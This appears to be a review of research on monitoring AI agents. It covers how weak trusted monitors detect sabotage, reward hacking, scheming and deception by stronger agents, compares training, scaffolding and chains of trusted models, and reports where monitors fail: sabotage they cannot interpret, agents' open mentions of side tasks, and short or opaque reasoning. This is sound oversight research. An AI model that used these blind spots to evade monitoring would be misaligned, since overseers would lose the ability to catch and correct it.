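The best evidence on whether fine-tuning adds ability comes from Storf and colleagues, who compared it with prompting on Kimi K2.6. They used synthetic transcripts to choose the best of 15 prompts, 12 of them written by frontier models. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 synthetic transcripts from STRIDE and Gloom. They then tested the prompted and fine-tuned versions on about 6,700 transcripts from five more realistic settings, in which agents ran real code or used simulated office and banking tools. The scores below are partial areas under the curve.

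| Setting | Untuned | Best of 15 prompts | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Personal-assistant tools | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| Code that runs language models | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Office tools (SHADE-Arena) | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

Choosing a better prompt raised the overall score by 0.19. Fine-tuning reached 0.907, which is within the best prompt's 95% confidence interval of 0.897 to 0.917. In this experiment, fine-tuning gave no measurable gain over the best prompt, so nearly all of the improvement seems to come from ability the model already had.

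The speed of learning suggests the same thing. The fine-tuned model did best on validation data after 20 training steps of 32 examples each, or 640 examples, and learning a new skill would probably take longer. Faster training made the monitor worse. Because the researchers had labelled every harmless transcript 1 and every harmful one 10, the model began to give almost nothing but those two scores, so it could no longer rank transcripts by how suspicious they were.

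Storf and colleagues call their fine-tuning experiment a lower bound on what training could achieve. They used one model and one simple method, and rewarded only the final score. The deliberative method also trains the monitor on a stronger model's reasoning, which could teach it something new. Testing this would require comparing a deliberative monitor with the same base model using a carefully chosen prompt. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a better prompt would have produced some of the gain attributed to deliberative training.

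Training should have an advantage over prompting because fine-tuning can in principle make more local changes to a monitor's behaviour. When Storf and colleagues rewrote a prompt to fix one kind of error, the monitor often made new errors elsewhere, because an instruction such as "be more suspicious of file deletions" affects its judgement of every transcript. The ceiling on prompted monitors' performance doesn't seem to come from the synthetic data alone. When the researchers chose and refined a prompt using 1,000 transcripts from the realistic settings, the resulting monitor scored 0.81, no better than the best ones they had developed on synthetic data.

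### Misbehaviour that nobody has labelled

Training requires labels, and people seem able to label only misbehaviour they recognise. If an agent does something harmful that no reviewer understands, nobody will label the transcript as harmful, and the monitor can't learn from it. Training might then help only with cases that somebody could have caught anyway.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by assigning the misbehaviour. Storf and colleagues gave an agent a harmful side task, removed the assignment from the transcript, and ran a program to check whether the agent had completed it. They labelled successful runs as scheming and runs with no side task as harmless. They excluded the unsuccessful runs, which were about 49% of those with a side task. These labels are correct even if no human reader could find the sabotage in the transcript.

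A correct label doesn't make the transcript understandable to the monitor, however. If an agent hides an error in mathematics that the monitor can't follow, the label shows that something is wrong but not what. The monitor may then learn to rely on incidental features of the harmful examples, such as length or style, and it will fail when those features change. The deliberative method guards against this by requiring a rationale grounded in evidence. But it drops any record for which the teacher can't write a good enough rationale, so the training data probably leave out many of the hardest cases to understand.

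Supporters of training can reply that a monitor doesn't have to understand everything. A broad specification describes deception and unauthorised goals in general rather than particular harmful acts, and rationales teach the monitor how to weigh evidence for them. When the monitors Storf and colleagues tested caught an agent, they often relied on fairly simple signs: unnecessarily complicated code, odd special cases, or a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did with its tools. A monitor could notice such signs in work it couldn't have done itself. When a new agent appears, the developer can assign it side tasks and collect new examples.

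How well this training works on new cases depends on how much they differ from the training examples. GPT-4o improved on new tasks, and deliberative monitors did well in new environments, but in both experiments the harmful examples had much in common. For example, an agent can leak a password through email or through a shell command, and the misbehaviour is similar even though the transcripts differ. Results are much worse when researchers withhold a whole kind of misbehaviour from training.

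Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct to classify behaviour as harmful or harmless. Training on safety violations in code reduced its miss rate on new examples of the same kind from 59% to zero, with a 3% false alarm rate. But the same training raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task instead of doing it, from 49% to 86%. Even after training on all 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of the specification gaming, which its training had not covered.

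These models answer only yes or no, so some of the extra misses may come from greater caution about raising an alarm rather than a loss of skill. Training on all the data did lower false alarms overall. Another model, fine-tuned on examples of sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken view), missed few cases of any kind of misbehaviour but wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless cases. Neither model learned to recognise misbehaviour in general.

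Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this ambiguity by setting the false positive rate at 1% on familiar harmless conversations. They trained a classifier based on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 and tested it on seven kinds of failure they had kept out of the training data. They also tried adding two novelty detectors, which measure how much a conversation differs from the safe training examples. One uses the model's internal activity, and the other uses how hard the text is to predict. The table gives the share of harmful conversations each version caught.

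| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With both novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
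| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, but those figures match the rows only if they include the familiar conversations. The classifier caught less than a third of the unfamiliar failures. On insecure code and false claims about tools, it did worse than flagging conversations at random, which would have caught about 1%. It had learned that such conversations were safe. For example, tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were labeled safe, and the classifier still treated them as safe when a call failed and the assistant lied about it.

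A classifier that had never seen insecure code caught none of it, while a model that Yang and colleagues trained on similar examples caught all of it. Both studies took their code examples from the same original dataset. The models and measures differ, and the perfect score may partly reflect the style of the synthetic examples. Still, the comparison suggests that for some kinds of misbehaviour, detection depends almost entirely on whether the training data include them.

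More varied training data help in some cases. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on six of the seven failures and tested it on the one they left out. They compared it with six classifiers that were each trained on one additional failure, counting a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single classifier did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the two approaches caught similar shares of most kinds of failure. Six classifiers can raise more false alarms between them than one, which favours them in this comparison, so the result may understate the value of variety. The deliberative researchers also got their largest gains from adding the data that differed most from their existing data, although not every addition helped.

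Novelty detectors address the labelling problem more directly, because they flag unfamiliar behaviour without anyone having to recognise it as harmful. With both detectors, the smallest model that Feng and colleagues tested in another family, at 1.5 billion parameters, matched or beat a classifier about 20 times its size that had no detector. But novelty detectors can also flag harmless behaviour that is unfamiliar. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier with the activity-based detector flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate.

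### The cost of retraining for each new model

A new frontier model will work in ways the monitor hasn't seen, so a developer that relies on training would need to repeat at least some of it with each release. The developer would have to run the new agent with and without side tasks, check the outcomes, produce and filter rationales, train the monitor, and set a new threshold. If the agent's sabotage is too subtle for the old teacher to explain, the developer also needs a stronger teacher, which may be untrusted.

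The amount of training data needed may be manageable. GPT-4o improved with 70 transcripts, and in the deliberative study, gains were large at first and then diminished as the training set grew from 204 to 8,688 records. But none of these teams retrained a monitor for a newer generation of agents, so their results give no direct estimate of the recurring cost of retraining.

Human labour is likely to be the main expense. In *SHADE-Arena*, annotators spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript. At that rate, reading 2,000 transcripts once would take about 3,400 hours. The annotators also weren't very accurate. They gave a harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a harmless one only about 65% of the time, compared with 86% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same small set. Developers who assign the side tasks don't have to buy labels of this quality, but people still have to design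 the environments and tasks. Kutasov and colleagues had to engineer each of theirs largely by hand and check it by reviewing tens of transcripts. Realistic test environments will probably become more expensive to build as agents take on longer and more specialised work.

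## The case for giving weak monitors more computation and structure

A developer can give a weak monitor more computation for each check instead of retraining it for each new agent. The monitor can reason for longer before scoring a transcript, or score the same transcript several times. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute. The developer can also change the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and division of work around the model. Neither approach needs labelled examples of the new agent's misbehaviour, so a developer can use both on the day the agent comes out.

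An early result suggested that a weak monitor can make up for much of its missing ability if it can read the right material. In *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check the company's most advanced reasoning model for reward hacking during training. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task. GPT-4o was a much weaker reasoner and programmer than the model it watched, but it was an effective monitor with only a prompt. It did much better when it could read that model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, than when it saw only actions and outputs.

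### How OpenAI scores monitors

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests more systematically what a monitor can learn about an agent. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 environments.

In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change the agent's prompt, for instance by adding a hint about the answer, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced what the agent did. In a process evaluation, the agent does a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the agent's output, such as whether its code cheats on the tests.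 Only outcome-property evaluations closely resemble a monitor's ordinary job. The other two mostly show how fully an agent's reasoning reveals what influenced it.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate, which is the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone:

score = TPR × TNR = TPR × (1 − FPR)

A monitor that flags a random fraction p of cases has a true positive rate of p and a true negative rate of 1 − p. Its score is the product of the two, p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.25 when p is one half and zero when the monitor flags everything or nothing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations, reports the square root of this product for outcome-property evaluations. For process evaluations, it reports only the true positive rate. An agent that solves one of these tasks must have taken one of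 the known routes, so there are no negative cases.

The score gives equal weight to the true positive and true negative rates, but a developer watching for rare events would not. A monitor with both rates at 90% scores 0.81, while one with a true positive rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 99% scores 0.79. At the imaginary company with 100,000 actions a day, the first monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms and the second about 1,000. A monitor can therefore score higher without being more useful to that company.

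Intervention evaluations also can't identify which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose an agent gives answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 50% of runs with it. The hint then caused about 60% of the B answers in the hinted runs, but the score depends on an estimate of that effect, which the researchers make from only 30 runs with the hint and 30 without. If a hint has no effect, chance will make it look effective about half the time.

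Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* by using 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether a hint clearly had an effect, and the other 12 to calculate the score. An apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be noise of this kind. The December paper used the older method, so its intervention scores are less reliable than its outcome-property scores.

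### What a monitor gains from longer reasoning

The OpenAI researchers had many monitors judge the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking, and varied how long each monitor reasoned. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models improved when they reasoned for longer. The score of a weaker monitor, o4-mini, rose faster with additional reasoning when it could read GPT-5 Thinking's chain of thought than when it could see only actions and answers.

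METR's comparison of visible and hidden reasoning showed that access to the agent's reasoning makes detection easier at a given level of effort. If OpenAI's result holds generally, each additional unit of computation also helps more when the monitor can see that reasoning. This is plausibly because a monitor that sees only the actions has to guess why the agent took them, and extra computation soon stops improving the guess. A chain of thought contains statements that the monitor can check one by one against the task and the actions.

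This is the most direct evidence that a developer can strengthen a weak monitor without changing its weights, but it comes from one company's evaluations and a single agent. OpenAI notes that each evaluation covers only one aspect of an agent's reasoning, and that the results may not apply to misbehaviour in real use. The upward trend also doesn't show how far the monitor can improve, and the agent can reason for longer too.

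### The limit on repeated sampling

A developer can also have the monitor judge a transcript several times and average the scores, which removes some of the randomness in the model's answers. The judgements can run in parallel, so this takes little extra time. With a single judgement, a few harmless transcripts get high scores by chance, and the developer has to set the threshold for flagging above most of them. Averaging reduces those scores, so the developer can lower the threshold and flag more of the harmful transcripts at the same false positive rate.

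The gain has a limit that follows from elementary statistics. Suppose the error in one judgement has variance s², and the errors in any two judgements of the same transcript have correlation r. The sum of n errors has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. The table shows how much of the original variance remains for three values of r.

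| Judgements averaged | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the correlation is 0.5, averaging four judgements reduces the variance to 0.625s², and averaging more can't reduce it below 0.5s². For any correlation, averaging n judgements achieves a fraction 1 − 1/n of the largest reduction possible through averaging, so two judgements achieve half of it and four achieve three quarters.

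The correlation measures how much of a monitor's error repeats across attempts. If a model accepts an agent's innocent explanation because it can't interpret the code, it will probably accept it again on the next attempt, and averaging only makes the wrong score more stable. Using different models or quite different prompts should lower the correlation, but weak models may well make the same mistakes.

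*Back to Basics* shows gains that level off in this way. The researchers averaged one to five scores from the model that gives the final judgement. The table shows the share of harmful transcripts each monitor caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Judgements averaged | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| 2 | 21% | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 23% | 58% | 46% |
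| 4 | 24% | 58% | 49% |
| 5 | 22% | 60% | 49% |

The test used 200 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts, so one percentage point is only two transcripts, and small differences are not meaningful. All three monitors improved with averaging, but five averaged judgements from GPT-4.1 mini still performed much worse than a single judgement from either of the others. The averaged judgements were also all based on the same excerpts, chosen in an earlier step. If that step left out the important command, none of the judgements could take it into account.

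### Missing evidence and unread evidence

A monitor can miss something because it failed to interpret the record correctly or because the record lacked the evidence. More computation can help only in the first case. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise.

In their model, an agent receives a prompt X, writes a chain of thought Z, and produces an output O. The monitor reads X and Z and tries to predict a property Y of the output, such as whether the code cheats. They first consider an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how likely each output is after a given chain of thought and judges every output correctly. They prove that reading the chain of thought improves even this monitor's accuracy by a limited amount:

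0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about Y for a reader who already knows the prompt. If it is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it is zero, the chain of thought doesn't help any monitor, however long the monitor reasons. The formula gives only an upper limit, which doesn't constrain the gain above 0.5 nats because it exceeds 100%.

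A second result concerns how far a real monitor falls short of the ideal one:

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap is large when the monitor can't predict the agent's output from the agent's reasoning. The elicitation error is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it were given that output. For instance, it may fail to recognise a certain change to a program as cheating. To reduce the information gap, the researchers suggest choosing a monitor that predicts the agent better, or training the monitor on samples of the agent's work. They list more computation at run time as a remedy for the elicitation error.

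They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, and their examples include the monitors that Arnav and colleagues found accepting a misleading rationale. That is encouraging for a developer who can give monitors more computation. The outlook would be worse if agents came to reason in a private code. The information gap would then be the larger problem, and the model best able to read the code would be another copy of the agent, which the developer doesn't trust.

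The theory applies to a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, but the first limit holds for any record. If a transcript includes a command that deletes a log, it contains the evidence whether or not the agent wrote about the deletion. The agent's reasoning then makes the evidence easier to read, which matters most when the monitor can't interpret the command.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) divide the problem similarly in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They have a model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They found that the frontier models of 2025 did well on both.

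Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor doesn't need to see every step of an agent's reasoning. An agent doing a long multiplication can skip "2 × 2 = 4" without hindering a monitor that already knows it. But a stronger agent can skip harder steps, and a weak monitor that can't fill them in is at a disadvantage to a strong one reading the same transcript.

It can be hard to tell which problem a monitor has. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested monitors on 1,995 steps in which the model gpt-oss-20b might reveal a secret. Each monitor was scored on how often it rated a step that leaked the secret higher than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. One text monitor scored 0.60, and GPT-5-nano scored 0.36. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scored 0.93 on the same stretch of reasoning.

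The researchers conclude that the signal is in the reasoning and that the text monitors miss it. The result doesn't quite establish that, because the internal activity behind a sentence can carry information that its words do not. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from information that no reader of the text could have found. The researchers also fitted the probe to labelled examples, while the text monitors had no such training, and this may explain some of the difference.

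Developers can give a monitor more evidence by letting the agent use more computation. OpenAI found that agents that reason for longer are easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller agent reasoning at length could come close to the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and the slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax".

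The researchers also asked agents follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint, and gave the monitor the agents' reasoning about those questions. This helped the monitor, especially when the agent had reasoned little the first time, and repeating the question helped further. Giving the monitor only the agents' replies helped less, because the agents admitted more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. A developer could ask follow-up questions only when a transcript already looks suspicious. These results are preliminary, and the method assumes that agents will remain candid in their reasoning when questioned.

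### Extracting evidence before judging it

A weak monitor may do worse if it has to read the whole record, even when the evidence is there. The study that introduced a method called extract-and-evaluate compared several ways of filtering a transcript, using two monitors, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three sets of sabotage tasks. In seven of eight combinations of monitor and test setting, the monitor did better with part of the record than with all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The agents often mentioned their side tasks openly, sometimes quoting them, and the monitors took this openness as a sign that the user had asked for the work, even though they had the user's full instructions.

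Extract-and-evaluate splits monitoring into two steps. The extractor reads the whole transcript and picks out suspicious excerpts without scoring them. The evaluator sees only those excerpts and a description of the assigned task, and gives the score. Because the evaluator reads less of the agent's own account, it more easily detects actions that don't belong to the task.

The method did best on single-step coding problems. With GPT-4.1 mini as both extractor and evaluator, it caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the best alternative at a 1% false positive rate. Replacing the evaluator with the stronger GPT-4.1 raised the gain to 31.5 points, and to 39 points for subtle sabotage. Nearly half of the 31.5-point gain therefore came from the stronger evaluator.

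*Back to Basics* tested the two roles separately on much longer transcripts, using monitors that also received automatically generated hints.

| Extractor | Evaluator | Harmful transcripts caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 21% |
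| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | 43% |

Upgrading only the evaluator achieved 85% of the gain in catch rate from upgrading both the extractor and the evaluator to Qwen3.6-Flash. With GPT-5.4 mini, the share was 68%. The researchers report 91% for GPT-5.4 mini because they measure how well the monitor ranks transcripts overall. At the low false positive rates a developer would need, the extractor seems to matter somewhat more than their summary implies.

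These results are useful mainly to a developer who wants to save money. The evaluator reads only a few excerpts, so the developer can afford the best trusted model for that step and use a cheaper one to read the whole transcript. A developer whose best trusted model is GPT-4.1 mini gets the 16.8 points, not the 31.5, or has to let an untrusted model give the final score.

Dividing the work can also lose evidence, because the evaluator can't recover an excerpt that the extractor left out. This happened in *SHADE-Arena*, where the extractor fairly often classified a side task as harmless and failed to pass on the most suspicious passages. Extract-and-evaluate did worse there than on the coding problems, and its inventors did not yet recommend it for practical use. In tests on sabotaged machine-learning work, they also found that spending more on monitoring soon brought much smaller improvements.

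They did find that filtering helped GPT-4.1 mini more than it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is promising for a developer restricted to weak models, since it suggests that dividing the work well can make up for some of the ability a weak monitor lacks. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, likewise found that a suitable scaffold can let weaker models monitor stronger agents.

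### Hints from conventional tools

An extractor still has to identify what is suspicious, which weak models often fail to do. *Back to Basics* uses ordinary software to do much of this work and give the monitor hints. One tool records which steps touched the same files or packages, so the monitor can see, for example, that the agent wrote a file early on and ran it much later. Security scanners flag patterns such as exposed passwords or changes to login settings. A third tool compares everything the agent did with a "task contract", a list of the operations the user's request allows, written by a model that sees only that request. The monitor reads the resulting hints beside the relevant steps.

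The hints helped all six monitors rank harmful transcripts above harmless ones, and raised the catch rate at a 5% false positive rate for five of them. The weakest monitors gained up to 19 percentage points over extract-and-evaluate without hints, and the somewhat stronger ones gained up to 8. The best monitor, Qwen3.6-Flash, caught 51.8% of harmful transcripts.

A monitor can benefit from task contracts without a stronger model to write them. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, and most monitors performed about as well with its contracts as with those from much stronger models. Several strong models failed to write usable contracts. A developer can therefore add contracts without letting an untrusted model influence the monitor's score.

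It is harder to say which hints matter. The researchers removed seven of them one at a time, and none of the removals hurt performance much across the three monitors tested. GPT-4.1 mini's catch rate never fell below its original 18%, and in three cases it rose to between 27% and 30%. Some of this is noise, because there were so few transcripts, but GPT-4.1 mini, the weakest monitor, may also have had more hints than it could use.

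Warnings about deception also improved detection, but the effect depended on their tone and on the monitor. The researchers added descriptions of how an agent might be trying to mislead the monitor, written in a neutral, measured or sceptical tone. At the 5% false positive rate, GPT-4.1 mini's detection rate rose from 18% to 31% with the neutral version but fell to 14% with the sceptical one. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 43% without a warning, about 42% with the neutral version and 60% with the sceptical one. The sceptical version seems to have made the weaker monitor suspicious of harmless work as well, which raises the threshold needed to keep false positives at 5%. A developer would have to tune such warnings to each monitor and check them on fresh transcripts, because picking the best of three tones on the test data exaggerates the gain.

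Even with hints, the monitors missed many attacks. The hints corrected only 21% to 32% of each type of failure. The researchers consider these monitors too weak to make the final decision about clever attacks and suggest using them as a first filter, followed by further checks.

### Debate and questioning

A developer can also use debate, with one model arguing that the agent misbehaved and another defending the agent. Exposing the other's errors helps each side win, so the monitor could draw on stronger models' understanding without having to trust either one.

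*No One Monitor Fits All*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared five monitoring strategies, including debate and interrogation, on two types of task, using five models as monitors. "Blind debate", in which the judge sees the arguments but not the transcript, performed best on average. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.31 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 needed no strategy beyond reading the transcript directly. GPT-4o-mini improved less than stronger models with every strategy, and the researchers conclude that current strategies do not significantly improve weak monitors.

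This is a serious objection to the whole approach, since it suggests that structure helps least where developers need it most. But the gains did not rise steadily with the monitor's strength. GPT-5 had little to gain because it already did well without help. The model that improved most was of middling strength, apparently good enough to judge an argument but not to work through the transcript alone.

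The weakest monitors in *Back to Basics*, by contrast, gained the most from hints. This may be because a hint that a command falls outside the task leaves the monitor with less to work out, and it comes from a neutral program. A debate adds to the monitor's work, because the monitor must resist whichever argument is wrong. Earlier debate studies found that judges below roughly GPT-4's level struggle with this unless trained. The explanation for the difference is still a guess, since the two sets of experiments used different models and tasks. If it is right, developers will get more from weak monitors by simplifying their work than by giving them arguments to weigh.

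### When the agent's reasoning becomes less informative

Several of these gains depend on the agent writing down reasoning that a monitor can use. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The company wrote that this showed the importance of auditing methods that look beyond the chain of thought.

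OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors that saw everything also did worse. Most of the gap in the chain-of-thought results came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty and often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in some environments, including one that tests for destructive actions.

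This is mostly missing evidence, in the terms of the information-theoretic analysis, so giving the monitor more computation should do little about it. OpenAI's results support that reading, because its monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, is far stronger than any in *Back to Basics* and still did worse on Astra. The exception was an environment of coding tasks that an agent can complete only by cheating. Astra's short chains of thought there used milder language for the cheating, and the monitor misjudged them even though the evidence was present. Better instructions or longer reasoning might help in that environment.

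Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that improvement is real, because in two environments Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI attributes the other parts to too little data or to monitor errors on Sol's transcripts. Across these evaluations, monitors that read the chain of thought still did substantially better than those limited to actions.

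OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the monitors that raised those flags read the chain of thought, lower monitorability could explain part of the drop.

A weak monitor would start from a lower level of detection and, if o4-mini's results are typical, would also gain less from each additional unit of reasoning. Hints drawn from the agent's actions should lose less of their value, since the monitors in *Back to Basics* gained from them without seeing any of the agent's reasoning. Those gains were modest, though, and the best monitor with hints still missed nearly half of the harmful transcripts.

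A developer can try to restore the evidence by accepting the monitorability tax, which here means making the agent reason for longer, or by asking it follow-up questions. It could also train the agent to produce reasoning closely tied to its outputs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train three models this way after their reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. Whoever builds the agent would have to adopt this training, and nobody has shown that it works on a model as capable as Astra.

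Changes in model design could further reduce the evidence available to monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass their internal work through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. A weak monitor would then have only the agent's actions to examine, however much computation it was given.

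## The case for a chain of successively stronger trusted models

Better training and scaffolding can improve a weak monitor, but the monitor still has to be weak enough to trust. Nested oversight would instead extend trust to stronger models, one at a time. A trusted model examines a somewhat more capable one, and if the new model passes, it becomes trusted and examines the next.

In a chain of successively stronger trusted models, no overseer has to judge a model far more capable than itself. METR's monitors missed more as the ratio of the agent's time horizon to their own rose. That ratio is 16 when a monitor with a one-hour horizon watches an agent with a sixteen-hour horizon. If the developer adds models with horizons of two, four and eight hours in between, the ratio is 2 at each step. The developer probably already has such models, because it built them on the way to the frontier.

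A working chain would also stop the capability gap between the monitor and the model it monitors from widening with every release. The last approved frontier model oversees the new one, so the gap is only the difference between two successive generations, and it stays constant if each generation improves by about as much as the one before. Training and scaffolding can't do this, and the chain does it only if every judgment about whether a model can be trusted is correct.

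### Early proposals and the first experiments

The idea goes back at least to 2018, when Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the method as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. Several copies of a weak model each answer a subquestion, and their combined answer is better than one copy could produce alone. The developer trains a new model to give that answer directly, and copies of the new model then answer the subquestions in the next round.

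Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. A reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and developers use its predictions to train other models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the recursive version, in which successively more capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simple chain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels, errors included. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

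gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak model − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% when trained on correct labels, a strong model that scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap. For the chain, the researchers put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest. Each model learned from the labels of the one below it and then labelled examples for the one above.

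| Task family | Gap recovered in a single step | Effect of intermediate sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Clear improvement, especially for the largest models |
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest models | Small improvement in preliminary experiments |
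| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | No improvement in preliminary experiments |

In chess, a strong model learned well from a slightly weaker supervisor but badly from a much weaker one, so several small steps worked better than one large step. On the other two task families, a larger gap did not reduce the share recovered, so smaller steps could do little to help. This is discouraging for monitoring, because one of those two, predicting people's preferences, is the closest of the three to a monitor's job. Burns and colleagues concluded that a simple chain of this kind would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

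Small steps may even lead models to copy more of their teachers' errors, since each model in the chain is only a little larger than its teacher. The researchers found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. In chess, the benefit of small steps evidently outweighed this drawback.

Later evidence is mixed. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) had a weak model supervise an intermediate one, which then supervised a stronger one, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B performed better and scored consistently lower on a measure of deception than when the weak model supervised it directly. The researchers suggest that the intermediate model understood some cases that the weak one did not, which left the strong model fewer cases in which it could deceive its supervisor. They describe the effect as partial.

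*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) questions the basic step in such a chain, which is training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. In its mathematical framework, a strong model trained briefly on these labels doesn't converge on the right answer, however much data it gets. The strong model's prior knowledge and the labels are both biased, and combining them doesn't generally cancel the biases. Adding more models to the chain would not fix this, because each step would have the same problem. In an accompanying experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

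In all of these experiments, the researchers had the correct answers and could measure how much each model had learned. An overseer deciding whether a more capable model has hidden aims has no correct answers to check against. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how skill passes along a chain of models, but much less about how trust does.

### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the oversight itself. They treated each act of oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They had many pairs of models play, and gave each model one Elo score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo scores come from chess, where the difference between two players' scores predicts who will win:

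P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. A Guard 400 points ahead wins about 91% of games, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

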